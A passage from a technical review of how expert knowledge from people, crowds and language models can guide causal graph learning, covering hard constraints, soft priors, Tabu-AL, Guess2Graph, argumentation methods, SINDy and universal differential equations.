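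Larsen and colleagues treat the experts' graph as the truth when they count errors, but it records the opinion of two people, who could be wrong. When Petersen and colleagues reviewed the links that only the algorithm had found, they judged most of them plausible. The experts may have overlooked these links, but it's also easy to think of a reason for almost any link between two facts about a person's life once somebody has pointed it out. Comparing the two graphs can't show whether the experts or the algorithm was wrong. It also doesn't measure how far the two experts disagreed, because they produced a single graph.

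Analysts can test a causal graph against data without assuming that any graph is right. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) describes a test of whether the independences implied by a graph fit the data better than those implied by the same graph with its variables shuffled. In the car club's graph, either a flat battery or an empty tank stops the car from starting, and a failure to start makes the driver late. The four variables can be assigned to the four positions in 24 ways. If the club's graph is correct, only the original assignment and the one that swaps battery and tank fit the data perfectly, so a random assignment fits as well as the true one with probability 2/24, or about 8 per cent. This graph therefore can't pass at the usual 5 per cent level even if it is correct. Larger graphs can, but a wrong graph from the same Markov equivalence class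 as the true one would pass just as easily. The paper's trials used simulated experts, who knew part of the true graph and guessed the rest, so the trials show how well the test works, not how well real experts do.

Specialists can reach very different results from the same data. *Let's DAG in* describes an exercise in ecology in which 174 research teams analysed the same two data sets and obtained strikingly different effects, some in opposite directions. One of the main reasons was that they included different variables in their models. The exercise did not compare causal graphs, but analysts usually rely on causal assumptions when they choose which variables to hold fixed, even if they never draw a graph.

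### Asking a crowd

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, propose collecting causal judgements from many people, each of whom knows only part of a system. As a precedent, they mention a project that built a causal network of 394 variables from the judgements of roughly 100 participants. Their own study used the Asia network, a textbook model of lung disease with eight variables and eight arrows. Twenty participants read descriptions of the variables and scored the causal relation between pairs of them.

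Some participants gave scores near the extremes for almost every pair, while others gave scores that varied widely from pair to pair. Some pairs also produced much more consensus than others. However, Lin and colleagues display the scores without their signs, which shows how strongly people believed in a link but hides disagreement about its direction. The network is a simplified teaching example, so even a perfect match with it would show agreement with the people who wrote it more than knowledge of lungs.

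Lin and colleagues want to describe each contributor by how much of the system they know, how often they are right, how confident they are and whether they are acting in good faith. A single weight per person is too crude, because a lung specialist may know a great deal about smoking but nothing about the risks of travel. One solution is to estimate a graph for each person and then combine the graphs. The other is to model every answer separately, as a product of the person's knowledge and the difficulty of the question, which uses scattered knowledge better but requires estimating far more parameters.

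The main difficulty is that people can share the same errors. Suppose 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if they all hold the same misconceptions, and these cover 40 per cent of the questions, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time, however many people are added. Lin and colleagues hope to catch widespread false beliefs by repeating questions, rewording them as questions about interventions and looking for inconsistent answers. This can expose carelessness, but it can miss false beliefs that people hold consistently.

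They acknowledge that this quality control is far from mature. They also leave open how to choose the most informative questions on a limited budget, how to keep out people who answer dishonestly, and whether to ask contributors to add arrows or to remove them. People find it easier to list the effects they know than to rule out all the others. But if someone hasn't mentioned an arrow, the analyst can't tell whether they rejected it or never thought about it, and the missing arrows are the strongest claims.

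### Language models as experts

A language model can judge all 231 pairs in the Danish study without tiring, from the variables' names alone. In an early test in 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names from a standard collection of about a hundred cause-effect pairs, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which variable was the cause. GPT-4 was right 97 per cent of the time, 13 percentage points better than the best existing algorithm. The two results are not directly comparable, because the algorithms worked from measurements without names, while GPT-4 saw only the names. Every pair in the collection also has a causal link, so GPT-4 only had to choose the direction. It did not have to recognise when there was no link, which is most of the work in drawing a graph.

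Kıcıman and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 had seen the collection during training. They gave it the beginning of each row in the data file and asked it to continue. It reproduced 61 per cent of the remaining cells, so it had memorised much of the file. The 97 per cent is therefore no guide to how well GPT-4 would do on pairs it had never read about. The test doesn't prove that GPT-4 got its answers from the file, though, since many other texts mention that mountains are cold.

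Matej Zečević and colleagues made a more general objection in the same year, calling language models "causal parrots". They argued that a model can learn from text that the words "altitude" and "temperature" tend to appear in sentences about one causing the other, and can then repeat the causal fact without being able to work out a new one. This hardly matters to an engineer who just needs correct, established facts about altitude, and human specialists also learn much of what they know from reading. The objection is much more serious for a new machine or a rare disease, because little has been written about it.

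Tao Feng and colleagues tested this with OLMo and BLOOM, two language models whose training text is public, so they could check how often a causal relation appeared in it. The models did well on relations that appeared often but generalised poorly to rare or new ones. False causal statements in the text also made the models less confident of the true ones. Both models are much weaker than current ones, so the size of the effect may have changed. In 2025, Ashutosh Srivastava and colleagues tested models on causal graphs from scientific papers published after the models' training had ended. The models were nearly perfect on well-known older benchmark graphs and far worse on the new ones. Part of that gap may be due to the graphs themselves, since new research tends to concern less obvious relations and can be wrong. Even so, accuracy on a well-known benchmark is a poor estimate of accuracy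 on an unfamiliar system.

Another way to prevent recitation is to replace the variables' names with letters. In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues did this, telling language models which variables were dependent or independent and asking which causal claims followed. The models did little better than chance. Additional training helped, but the scores dropped again when the researchers changed the letters or the wording. In 2025, Kacper Kadziolka and Saber Salehkaleybar found that models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek-R1, did much better. This is progress in reasoning, but it doesn't make a model a better source of expert knowledge. Without the names, the task is to carry out something like the PC algorithm step by step, which an ordinary program already does without errors.

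*From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) lists further weaknesses that other researchers have reported. Language models change their answers when somebody rewords the question, do worse as graphs get more complicated, sometimes return graphs with cycles, and state levels of confidence that don't match how often they are right. The mismatch in confidence is a particular problem for anyone who wants to weight the models' votes. Hiremath and colleagues therefore use an expert's guesses only to decide the order in which an algorithm runs its tests.

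Ding and colleagues try to get reliable answers from a panel of language-model experts with different reasoning styles. For each pair of variables, the panel votes on a fixed series of small questions: whether the two are connected through a common cause, whether they are independent, whether a hidden factor drives both, and which way the arrow runs. If each expert is wrong with a probability of at most α, and their errors are independent, then M questions put to m experts each lead to the right relation with a probability of at least

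1 − M × exp(−2m(0.5 − α)²)

With four questions and an α of 0.3, 55 experts are enough to guarantee 95 per cent. But this assumes their errors are independent, which is hard to believe. Language models learn from largely the same text, and if the experts are one model with different instructions, they share all of its misconceptions. As with the crowd, adding experts then doesn't correct their shared errors. A language model is also a doubtful check on a human crowd's false beliefs, a use Lin and colleagues suggest, because it learned from text written by people who may hold those beliefs.

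The panel's confidence score has a similar limit. Other instances of the model generate arguments for the opposite answer, and the score falls if the experts' votes change. This is a sensible way to find unstable answers, but a false answer would still get a high score if the votes stayed the same. Oddly, any change in the votes lowers the score, even if the counter-arguments make the panel more unanimous in its original answer.

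### Asking for the order instead of the arrows

Errors also depend on the question. In *Causal Order* (2023), Aniket Vashishtha and colleagues propose asking imperfect experts, human or artificial, which variables come before which, instead of which directly cause which. The car club shows why this is easier. If the list of variables includes whether the car starts, there should be no arrow from a flat battery to the driver's lateness, because the battery affects lateness only through the failure to start. If the list omits that variable, there should be one. An expert who considers only the battery and the lateness cannot know whether to draw the arrow, but the battery comes before the lateness in both cases.

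An order is also enough for many purposes. If there are no hidden common causes, one can estimate the effect of X on Y by holding fixed everything that comes before X in the order, without knowing which of those variables directly cause X. An expert who can consistently say which of two variables comes first needs only about 70 comparisons to sort 22 variables, instead of the 231 that a full graph requires.

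*Causal Order* also considers questions about three variables at a time, which let the expert avoid cycles. If A causes C and C causes B, then B cannot cause A. But only two of the nine possible combinations of answers about the pairs A–C and B–C rule out an answer about A and B. In the other seven, the expert still has to know the answer.

Even an order based on dates can be wrong if someone confuses when a thing happened with when it was measured. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a child who takes a test at school and has their genes analysed as an adult. The test result was recorded first, but the genes existed before the test and may have affected the result. When two variables affect each other, as with predators and prey, the question of which comes first has no right answer unless it specifies the times.

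## How can expert knowledge guide the learning of a causal graph?

An expert's statement can contradict the data, so anyone combining the two has to decide how much weight to give the statement. Under a hard constraint, the algorithm may only return graphs that agree with the expert. A soft prior expresses the statement as a probability, which the data can outweigh. Several newer methods give the expert a narrower role, such as answering questions that the data leave open.

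### Hard constraints

Constantinou, Guo and Kitson (2021), in *The impact of prior knowledge on causal structure learning*, mention that an algorithm may conclude that the dancers' moves influence the music. A hard constraint could prevent this mistake. Suppose a club records the tempo of the music (X), how fast people dance (Y) and sales at the bar (Z). X and Z are dependent, but independent given Y. An algorithm like PC then returns X − Y − Z, in which Y is not a collider and neither link has a direction. Three graphs fit this result: X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z.

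The manager says that X comes before Y, which makes the first link X → Y. The second link must then be Y → Z, because Z → Y would make Y a collider, which the tests have ruled out. The full graph is X → Y → Z, and the second link may exist because dancing makes people thirsty. This inference uses one of four rules that Christopher Meek published in 1995 for working out what follows from a partly directed graph and a set of expert statements. Another rule turns A − C into A → C if the graph contains A → B → C, because the opposite arrow would create a cycle.

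The rules spread the expert's errors to other arrows, though they introduce none of their own. Suppose that drinks make people dance faster and that the DJ matches the music to the dancing. The true graph is then Z → Y → X, and both learned arrows are wrong. More observational data will not reveal the mistake, because the true graph and the learned one imply the same independences. In a chain of ten variables without colliders, one false statement about the first pair can reverse all nine arrows.

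A false statement that two things are unrelated can do even more damage. Hiremath and colleagues construct a case in which one variable causes three others that are otherwise unconnected. Suppose a cold night flattens a car's battery, freezes its lock and ices its windscreen, but an expert insists that temperature is unrelated to all three. PC tests whether two variables are still related when their neighbours are held fixed, and the expert's constraint removes temperature from every list of neighbours. The algorithm therefore never checks whether flat batteries and frozen locks still go together on equally cold nights. It links the three effects to one another and gets all six pairs of variables wrong, however much data it has.

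Some correct statements from an expert improve the learned graph much more than others. Constantinou and colleagues tested five algorithms with ten kinds of knowledge, including required arrows, forbidden links, partial orders in time and a rough graph to start the search from. Required arrows generally helped most, followed by required links without a direction. Kitson and Constantinou (2023), in *Causal discovery using dynamically requested knowledge*, counted missing, extra and reversed arrows as errors. They found that errors fell by around 20 per cent when the expert supplied a fifth of the true arrows, and by 60 per cent when the expert supplied half.

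Much of that improvement may come simply from giving the algorithm part of the answer. If errors were spread evenly, adding the supplied arrows to the finished graph would by itself correct a fifth or a half of the missing and reversed arrows.

Forbidding arrows had little effect. It helps only if the algorithm would otherwise have drawn the forbidden arrow. Alarm, a standard test network about monitoring patients, has 37 variables and 46 of the 1,332 possible arrows between them. An expert could correctly forbid the other 1,286, but an algorithm would never draw most of those anyway.

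An expert may give only a partial order of events in time, for example by saying that C happened before A without dating B. A program that only forbids the arrow A → C will still accept A → B → C, in which a later event influences an earlier one. Constantinou and colleagues therefore extended the ban to indirect paths. Checking those paths takes computing time, and they found that permitting fewer graphs does not always make the search faster. They also found that expert knowledge generally mattered less as the amount of data grew, although a few kinds became more useful.

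### Soft priors

A soft prior uses Bayes' rule. For a graph G and data D,

log P(G|D) = log P(D|G) + log P(G) + constant

P(G) is the probability that the expert gives the graph before seeing the data, and P(D|G) is the probability of the data if the graph is right. The constant is the same for every graph. If P(G) is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity and the graph is ruled out whatever the data, so a hard constraint is the extreme case of a prior.

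For two normally distributed variables, the graphs X → Y and Y → X are Markov equivalent, and the usual scores give them the same P(D|G). If the expert gives X → Y a probability of 0.9 and Y → X a probability of 0.1, the logarithms of these priors differ by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. No number of observations changes that difference, so the probability of X → Y stays at 0.9, and such data can never correct a wrong expert. If the algorithm reports only the most probable graph, it will report X → Y, just as it would under a hard constraint, even if the prior is only 0.51.

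The outcome is different when data can distinguish the graphs. Suppose the expert is 90 per cent sure that X and Y have no link, the only alternative is X → Y, and the correlation in the data is 0.1. Half the difference in BIC approximates the difference in log P(D|G), so the arrow's advantage after n observations is about

−(n/2) ln(1 − 0.1²) − ½ ln(n)

Without an expert, the algorithm would add the arrow once the advantage becomes positive, at about 640 observations. With the expert's mistaken doubt, the advantage has to exceed 2.2, which takes about 1,140 observations, or about 500 more. After 5,000 observations the advantage is 20.9, and the expert's doubt hardly matters.

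Data can override an expert's prior only on questions that the data could have settled without it. Experts can add the most where observations leave the direction of an edge open, but on those directions the model can be no more reliable than the expert.

Hiremath and colleagues, following work by Xingyu Wu and others, object that the data term grows with the sample while the prior does not, so the data eventually outweigh the prior. This is acceptable when the prior is a real probability, because it is how data correct a mistaken expert. The objection is stronger against methods that add an arbitrary bonus for agreeing with the expert, since nobody knows how many observations such a bonus is equivalent to. Hiremath and colleagues also point out that fast searches need a score that is a sum of separate terms, one for each variable. A prior about an indirect effect cannot be split this way.

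Some methods instead shift the result of an independence test towards the expert's opinion. In a common test, the 5 per cent threshold is 3.84. Subtracting 2 from the test statistic lowers the false alarm rate to 1.6 per cent and adding 2 raises it to 17.5 per cent, so it is misleading to still report either as a 5 per cent test.

### An order instead of a graph

*Causal Order* proposes asking experts which variables come first. It shows that if an expert who makes no mistakes judges each pair of variables in isolation, the resulting graph has one false arrow for every effect that is only indirect, but the order is always correct.

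The paper describes two ways to use such an order. The first is to find the links with PC, then use the order to direct those that PC leaves undirected. This cannot add or remove a link, so the expert's mistakes can affect only the directions. The second is to give the order to CaMML, a score-based method that accepts prior probabilities. If the expert's answers contain a cycle, the variables in the cycle share one place in the order.

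The tests used seven networks and counted how many true arrows ran against the learned order. With 250 observations from a medical network called Child, which has 25 arrows, an order from language models reduced this count for PC from 5.75 to 4. With 10,000 observations, it reduced the count for CaMML from 2.8 to 1. The results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that expert orders help consistently. Adding an order never hurt PC at either of these sample sizes, but it made CaMML worse in four cases, two with language models and two with human volunteers. On a seven-variable version of the Asia network with 10,000 observations, the volunteers' order raised CaMML's count from 2 to 3. The volunteers also had help from a program with access to the true graph, which broke ties in their votes.

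### Questions during the search

An expert who states everything in advance will spend much of that effort on matters the data would have settled. Kitson and Constantinou have the algorithm select the questions instead. Their method, Tabu-AL, extends Tabu, a score-based search that repeatedly adds, deletes or reverses an arrow, choosing the change that most improves the BIC score. Tabu can also accept a few changes that worsen the score to escape a local optimum. In Tabu-AL, certain changes trigger a question to the expert. If the expert rejects the change, the program records a constraint and looks for a different change.

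They compared four triggers for questioning the expert. One fires when the data contain too few cases of the relevant combinations of values, one when the two halves of the data give different scores, and one when a proposed change to the graph would barely alter the score. The most successful trigger fires when the algorithm is about to add an arrow and the reverse arrow would score exactly the same. Ordinary Tabu chooses arbitrarily here, and its choice can depend on column order in the data file. With this trigger, about 95 per cent of the questions concerned only the direction of a link that really existed.

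The experiments used 16 networks with 8 to 109 variables and between 1,000 and 100,000 simulated observations. A program with access to the true graph answered questions in place of an expert. The measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of learned arrows that are correct) with recall (the share of true arrows that the algorithm found). When all answers were correct, asking one question for every two variables raised F1 by 0.207 on average, compared with at most 0.162 for the other triggers. The gain was 0.366 on a nine-variable network about football but only 0.030 on a 28-variable network about diarrhoea.

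Asking the expert one question for every eight variables still raised F1 by 0.083, about as much as collecting ten times more data. This comparison overstates the expert's value, because no amount of observational data can determine the direction of the arrows that Markov equivalence leaves open, and the score penalised the algorithm for every one of those it got wrong.

Kitson and Constantinou then deliberately introduced errors into the expert's answers. They did the same with an expert who listed required arrows before the search. The experts gave one answer or required arrow for every two variables. The table shows the average gain in F1.

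| Share of expert input that is correct | Questions during the search | Required arrows listed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.138 | 0.168 |
| 80% | 0.096 | 0.143 |
| 67% | 0.063 | 0.115 |

A wrong answer is harmful because it remains a hard constraint for the rest of the search. One wrong answer in ten removed a third of the benefit. Errors in a list of required arrows did less harm, and the list still raised F1 by 0.041 when half of its arrows were false. But being half right means different things in the two columns. An expert who gets half of all directions right does no better than chance, whereas one who lists required arrows for the Alarm network and gets half of them right knows a great deal, since an arrow picked at random would be correct only 3.5 per cent of the time.

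A mixture of nine forbidden arrows to one required arrow did much worse. When a tenth of the mixture was wrong, the gain was 0.005, and with more errors than that, the expert made the graph worse. Tabu-AL comes with no theorem about how inaccurate an expert can be before its graphs get worse too.

### Guesses that only change the order of tests

Hiremath and colleagues wanted a method in which even a very bad expert could not make the result worse, given enough data. Their Guess2Graph framework uses the expert's guess at the whole graph only to choose the order of the tests, and it deletes links based solely on the test results.

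The order in which PC tests links matters because it deletes a link as soon as one test finds independence, and each extra neighbour adds more tests. Suppose one end of a true link has three other neighbours, which gives eight possible sets of neighbours to hold fixed, with one test for each. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding independence, and these errors are unrelated, the link has a 66 per cent chance of surviving all eight. If the algorithm has already removed a false link to one of the neighbours, only four tests remain and the chance rises to 81 per cent. Starting with the links that the expert thinks are probably false therefore helps the algorithm keep the true ones.

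One version, PC-Guess, keeps PC's rounds, in which tests that hold few variables fixed come first, and changes only the order in which links are tested within each round. The other, gPC-Guess, finishes all the tests for one link before moving on to the next, so it can remove a suspicious link at once. With unlimited data, both find the right links whatever the expert says, provided that the tests become reliable as data accumulate and PC's usual assumptions hold. For gPC-Guess, Hiremath and colleagues also prove that the chance of getting every link right rises with the expert's accuracy. If the expert is right at least half the time, this chance is no lower than when the same algorithm tests the links in random order. For PC-Guess, they could prove these two results only for each round separately.

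The comparison with a random order is weaker than it sounds, because gPC-Guess follows the expert instead of running the more reliable tests first, as ordinary PC does. In simulations with 20 variables and 100 observations, gPC-Guess was the most accurate method only when the expert was right about at least 70 per cent of the links.

The theorem also assumes that the expert is equally accurate about links that exist and links that don't, and that errors on different links are independent. Real experts can be accurate overall without helping the algorithm. The Danish experts' graph had 30 links among 231 pairs, so anyone who said there were no links would have agreed with it on 87 per cent of the pairs. That guess would put all the links in the same group, which would neither help nor harm the algorithm.

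On 100 measurements of 11 signalling proteins, gPC-Guess's F1 score for links rose by over 30 percentage points as a simulated expert went from random guesses to always being right. PC-Guess barely improved. With guesses from Claude Opus 4.1, a language model released in 2025, gPC-Guess scored roughly 10 points higher than the methods without an expert. The protein network is a popular textbook example, so the correct answer may have been in Claude's training data. With experts who were worse than random, F1 fell by about 8 per cent.

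This safety limits how much the expert can contribute. Guess2Graph uses the expert only to find links, which the tests would eventually have found anyway. It ignores the expert's opinion about directions, so in the club example it would return X − Y − Z whether the manager was right or wrong. No method can both use the manager's statement to direct those links and guarantee the right answer when the manager is mistaken.

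### Experts as arbiters between algorithms

Different causal discovery algorithms usually produce different graphs. Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, run eight algorithms and ask an expert about the disagreements. Their program accepts a link between two variables if more than half of the algorithms find it. If only a minority do, it asks the expert whether a causal relation is plausible. For each accepted link, it accepts a direction if at least 90 per cent of the algorithms that found the link agree on it, and otherwise asks the expert for the direction. It skips any arrow that would create a cycle. After two questions per variable, it stops asking and uses majority vote.

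Tench and Demeester offer no formal guarantee for their method and rely on experiments. They simulated data from seven networks, with and without added errors. They also simulated an expert who was right about 70 per cent of the links and 90 per cent of the directions. A small language model, GPT-5 nano, came close to these figures on average. On clean data, the method had a significantly higher F1 than Tabu-AL in 20 of 24 comparisons. It also beat the best of its eight algorithms, chosen with hindsight, in 16 of 28 comparisons.

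More questions did not always help. The table averages over all the networks and sample sizes.

| Questions allowed per variable | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| no limit | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The expert's answers add true arrows that most algorithms missed, but they also add false ones. Tench and Demeester made the expert approve indirect relations as well as direct ones, because people and language models often can't tell them apart. When they asked the expert about every link, including those on which most algorithms agreed, F1 usually fell, presumably because an imperfect expert had more chances to reject true links.

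The method's F1 score rose linearly with the expert's accuracy, overtaking that of a similar method without an expert when the expert was right around 50 per cent of the time. Below that accuracy, leaving the expert out would give better results.

The method is weak because it assumes that disagreement between the algorithms shows where the errors are. All eight algorithms learn from the same data, and many rely on similar assumptions. If the cancelling effects in Hesslow's example lead all of them to infer that thrombosis causes pregnancy, the program will never consult a doctor, who could have corrected the error immediately.

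### Letting statements compete

Another approach treats both the expert's statements and the test results as claims that the program may have to drop. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (Li and Russo, 2026) builds on a method called Causal ABA, which uses argumentation, a branch of logic for reasoning with conflicting claims. One claim attacks another if they cannot both be true of the same acyclic graph. The program looks for a set of claims that do not conflict and that fit at least one graph. If there is none, it drops the least credible test result and searches again.

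Li and Russo illustrate this with education, race, occupation and income. In their model, education and race both affect occupation, occupation affects income, and education also affects income directly. Simulated data gave 23 test results. One result, that education and race are independent, was correct. Another, that they are independent given occupation, was false. Both could be true only if education or race had no connection with occupation, but other results contradicted this. PC-style methods use both results and return a partly wrong graph. The argumentation program discarded the false result and recovered the true graph.

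The independences that the program accepts are guaranteed to match those that the graph implies, but the accepted claims may still be false.

Li and Russo use a language model as the source of expert knowledge. They ask it five times which arrows the graph should or should not contain, and keep only the statements that appear in all five answers. The prompts give the names and descriptions of the variables but no data. A required arrow counts only if the tests have left a link between the two variables, so the language model can direct links but not create them. To make it harder for the model to reproduce a published graph, Li and Russo also built random test graphs from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims. They report competitive results on these graphs and on standard networks.

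The method can expose an expert's error only if the error conflicts with other information. In the club, the manager's false statement that the music comes before the dancing contradicts none of the tests, so it would go undetected. Suppose a bartender adds, correctly, that drinking comes before dancing. Together, the two statements make dancing a collider, which the tests rule out. At least one of the two statements or the test result must be wrong, though logic alone isn't enough to identify which. A second expert is therefore useful even on a question that the data leave open, because two statements can together contradict the data when neither does on its own.

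### Choosing an experiment

An experiment can answer questions that neither the expert nor the observations can. Kitson and Constantinou suggest that their algorithm could stop at a difficult question so that somebody can investigate it, then start again with the answer as a constraint. Other researchers have designed algorithms that choose which experiments to run.

In the club, the ideal experiment would randomise how fast people dance. If only bar sales changed, the graph would be X → Y → Z. If only the music changed, it would be X ← Y ← Z, and if both changed, X ← Y → Z. Dancing speed is hard to randomise, but the DJ can easily play music at random tempos. If the dancing changes with the tempo, the manager is right. If it doesn't, either of the other two graphs is still possible.

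We can judge how well randomising the music substitutes for randomising the dancing by comparing the expected information from each in bits, where a fair coin toss gives one bit. If all three graphs are equally likely, randomising the dancing gives 1.58 bits and randomising the music gives 0.92. If the manager's graph has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, the figures are 0.57 and 0.47. Given the manager's opinion, the easy experiment is almost as informative as the ideal one, because the main uncertainty left is whether the manager is right.

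When an expert contradicts the learned graph, the best experiment is one for which the two predict different results. In Hesslow's example, a doctor would say that the pill causes thrombosis directly, while the algorithm concludes that it does not cause thrombosis at all. A trial that randomised only the pill could not settle the disagreement. The trial should randomise the pill among women who cannot become pregnant for reasons unrelated to thrombosis. The algorithm's graph then predicts no change in thrombosis, while the doctor's model, with the coefficients used earlier, predicts a rise of 0.3 for every unit of the pill.

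## How can known equations and concepts be built into a learned model?

Experts often know more about a system than which variables cause which. A biologist may know how fast prey multiply when nothing eats them, and a radiologist knows which features of a knee matter for diagnosing arthritis. Engineers can build both kinds of knowledge into a statistical learning model without running a causal discovery algorithm.

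### Choosing terms from a list

The least an expert can supply is a list of terms that might appear in the equation. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, describe a program that picks out the few that do. Their method, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), solves

Ẋ = Θ(X)Ξ

Ẋ is a table of the rates of change at each moment, Θ(X) is a table of the values of every candidate term at the same moments, and Ξ holds the unknown coefficients. For predators and prey, the candidates might be 1, X₁, X₂, X₁², X₁X₂ and X₂², which makes twelve coefficients for the two equations. The program finds the coefficients that fit best, sets those smaller in magnitude than a threshold λ to zero, refits the rest, and repeats until nothing changes. With good data, four coefficients remain nonzero, ε₁ and −γ₁ in the first equation and −ε₂ and γ₂ in the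 second.

The threshold can also delete a real term. With the rates that Peters and colleagues used, the coefficient of X₁X₂ is −0.05. If the ecologist counts predators individually instead of in hundreds, the coefficient becomes −0.0005, and a threshold of 0.01 removes the term even though the pond hasn't changed. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026) recommends rescaling the candidate terms when their sizes differ a lot.

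Noise is a bigger problem, because the method needs rates of change and people usually measure only amounts. In the simulation by Peters and colleagues, the prey population never changes faster than about 0.03 per time unit. If an ecologist counts the prey once per time unit with a typical error of 0.05, the difference between two successive counts has a typical error of 0.07, more than twice the fastest real change. *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology* (2025) tried SINDy on a simulated chemical oscillator with three variables. SINDy recovered the exact equations from clean measurements of all three, but it failed when the measurements had 5 per cent noise or when the list contained only first-order terms. It also failed with one variable missing, even when the list went up to eighth-order terms.

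Brunton and colleagues called their algorithm, SINDy, "remarkably robust to noise". *AutoSINDy* (2026) reports that standard SINDy, given noisy data and 50 candidate terms, returned an equation with 92 operators for a simple oscillator whose true equation has 3, and one with 187 operators for a damped pendulum whose true equation has 4. These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because Brunton and colleagues smoothed their estimated rates of change and had many more measurements than candidate terms, but many users have worse data.

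Equations grow like this because some candidate terms are almost interchangeable over the range of the data. For a pendulum at an angle x of up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, sin x and x − x³/6 differ by less than 0.001. At 3 radians, the first is 0.14 and the second is −1.5. An equation that used x − x³/6 instead of sin x would fit small swings closely but fail badly on a large one. An expert who knows that the effect of gravity depends on sin x can remove the cubic term from the candidates before the program is given any data.

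### Known terms and a learned remainder

Sometimes experts know part of the equation itself. Suppose an ecologist knows how fast the prey breed and how fast the predators die, but not how the species affect each other. Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, would write

dX₁/dt = ε₁X₁ + U₁(X₁, X₂)

dX₂/dt = −ε₂X₂ + U₂(X₁, X₂)

where U₁ and U₂ are the outputs of a small neural network. A program solves these equations from the starting populations, compares the solution with the counts, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error. This avoids estimating rates of change from noisy counts. If training succeeds, U₁ comes close to −γ₁X₁X₂ and U₂ to γ₂X₁X₂, and sparse regression on the network's outputs can turn them into formulas.

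In one test, Rackauckas and colleagues had 61 simulated counts of the prey but only 6 of the predators. The regression kept only the product X₁X₂ in each equation, with coefficients of about 0.92 and 0.81, where the true sizes were 0.9 and 0.8. They also filled the gaps between the predator counts in four different ways, applied SINDy directly to each result, and got four wrong equations. In one of these, the predators always decline, however much prey there is.

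The method is much less dependable than this example suggests. When Rackauckas and colleagues repeated the training with different amounts of noise, it recovered the right formulas in about half of the 498 runs that finished. Most of the failed runs they show appear to fit the data well. They had not tuned the method, so the success rate could probably be higher, but an ecologist with real counts still couldn't tell from a good fit whether the formulas were right. *Bayesian Inference for Missing Physics* (2026) more cautiously returns ten plausible formulas for the same missing interaction. Many of them include the product of the predator and prey populations, but usually without the right coefficient.

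Rackauckas and colleagues also used records of hares and lynx around Hudson Bay from 1900 to 1920, and again recovered the product terms. The result is encouraging, but nobody knows the true equations for these animals, and about twenty yearly records per species are too few to rule out many alternatives.

If the breeding rate is unknown too, the network can absorb part of it. For any number c,

ε₁X₁ + U₁ = (ε₁ + c)X₁ + (U₁ − cX₁)

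so the data determine the sum but not how it divides between the known term and the network. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) suggests fitting the known equation first and then training only the network, or penalising the network for being large. Fitting the known part first works if the expert's equation is nearly complete. It would go wrong here, where predation is missing altogether. Over a full cycle the prey end up where they began, so a least-squares fit of dX₁/dt = ε₁X₁ to their rates of change gives a breeding rate of zero.

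A better remedy, where experts know enough, is to restrict which functions the network can learn. Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, require, for example, that a rate is never negative, or that it never falls as a certain quantity rises. They found that such restrictions can make the learned function substantially better determined. To check whether the data determine the function in a particular case, they train the model 100 to 200 times from different random starting values and compare the results. If models that fit well have learned very different functions, the data don't determine the function. Agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because other functions might fit equally well but be ones that the network can't represent or the training method can't find. Their experiments used simulated reactions with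 a known noise level, so the results are a best case.

Philipps, Schmid and Hasenauer (2025), in *Current state and open problems in universal differential equations for systems biology*, tested more realistic conditions. They took a seven-variable model of how cells break down sugar and replaced one process with a neural network. The network received all seven variables as inputs, though the process depends on only one of them. Training from a single starting point failed even with fairly good data. They then trained each model from 10,000 starting points, and only a fraction of these runs predicted well. Penalising large network weights made success more than four times as likely. But the function the network learned still did not resemble the true mechanism, possibly because the seven variables oscillate in similar ways.

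In a hybrid model, experts write one part and another part is learned. Philipps and colleagues' results on real measurements of STAT5, a signalling protein, show how easily the learned part can overfit. Their hybrid model, with 153 adjustable parameters, fit the 48 data points more closely than an established model with 9, but the extra parameters gave it a worse BIC score (766 against 311, where lower is better). In another version, they forced the network to conserve mass, and it correctly identified the only form of the protein that mattered for the missing process. They call the resulting formula cautiously interpretable. However, its coefficient for that form was about 150 times smaller than in the established model, and most of its output came from a constant term that the established model doesn't have.

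Results may be better where the unknown part is small. In *Universal differential equations for quantifying NF-κB—p53 signaling crosstalk*, Kaya, Kodragjini and colleagues (2026) used the approach on experimental data to measure how two signalling pathways in cells affect each other. They found that it robustly recovered this interaction from simulated data with measurement noise.

### Penalising violations of a known equation

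A physics-informed neural network is for cases where experts know the whole equation and want its solution. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, use the example of a pattern that a steady flow carries along, like dye in a stream. If u is the amount of dye at place x and time t, and β is the speed of the flow, then

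∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

The network takes x and t as inputs and outputs an estimate û. Training minimises

L = (1/N₀) Σ(û − u₀)² + (λ/N) Σ(∂û/∂t + β ∂û/∂x)² + L_B

The first term compares the network's output with the known starting pattern u₀ at N₀ points. The second penalises breaking the equation at N other points, with a weight λ that the engineer chooses, and L_B penalises errors at the edges of the region. The network can break the law of physics, though this increases the loss, whereas the known terms in the hybrid predator-prey equations always hold exactly. Unlike a soft prior on a causal graph, λ isn't a probability that the expert is right.

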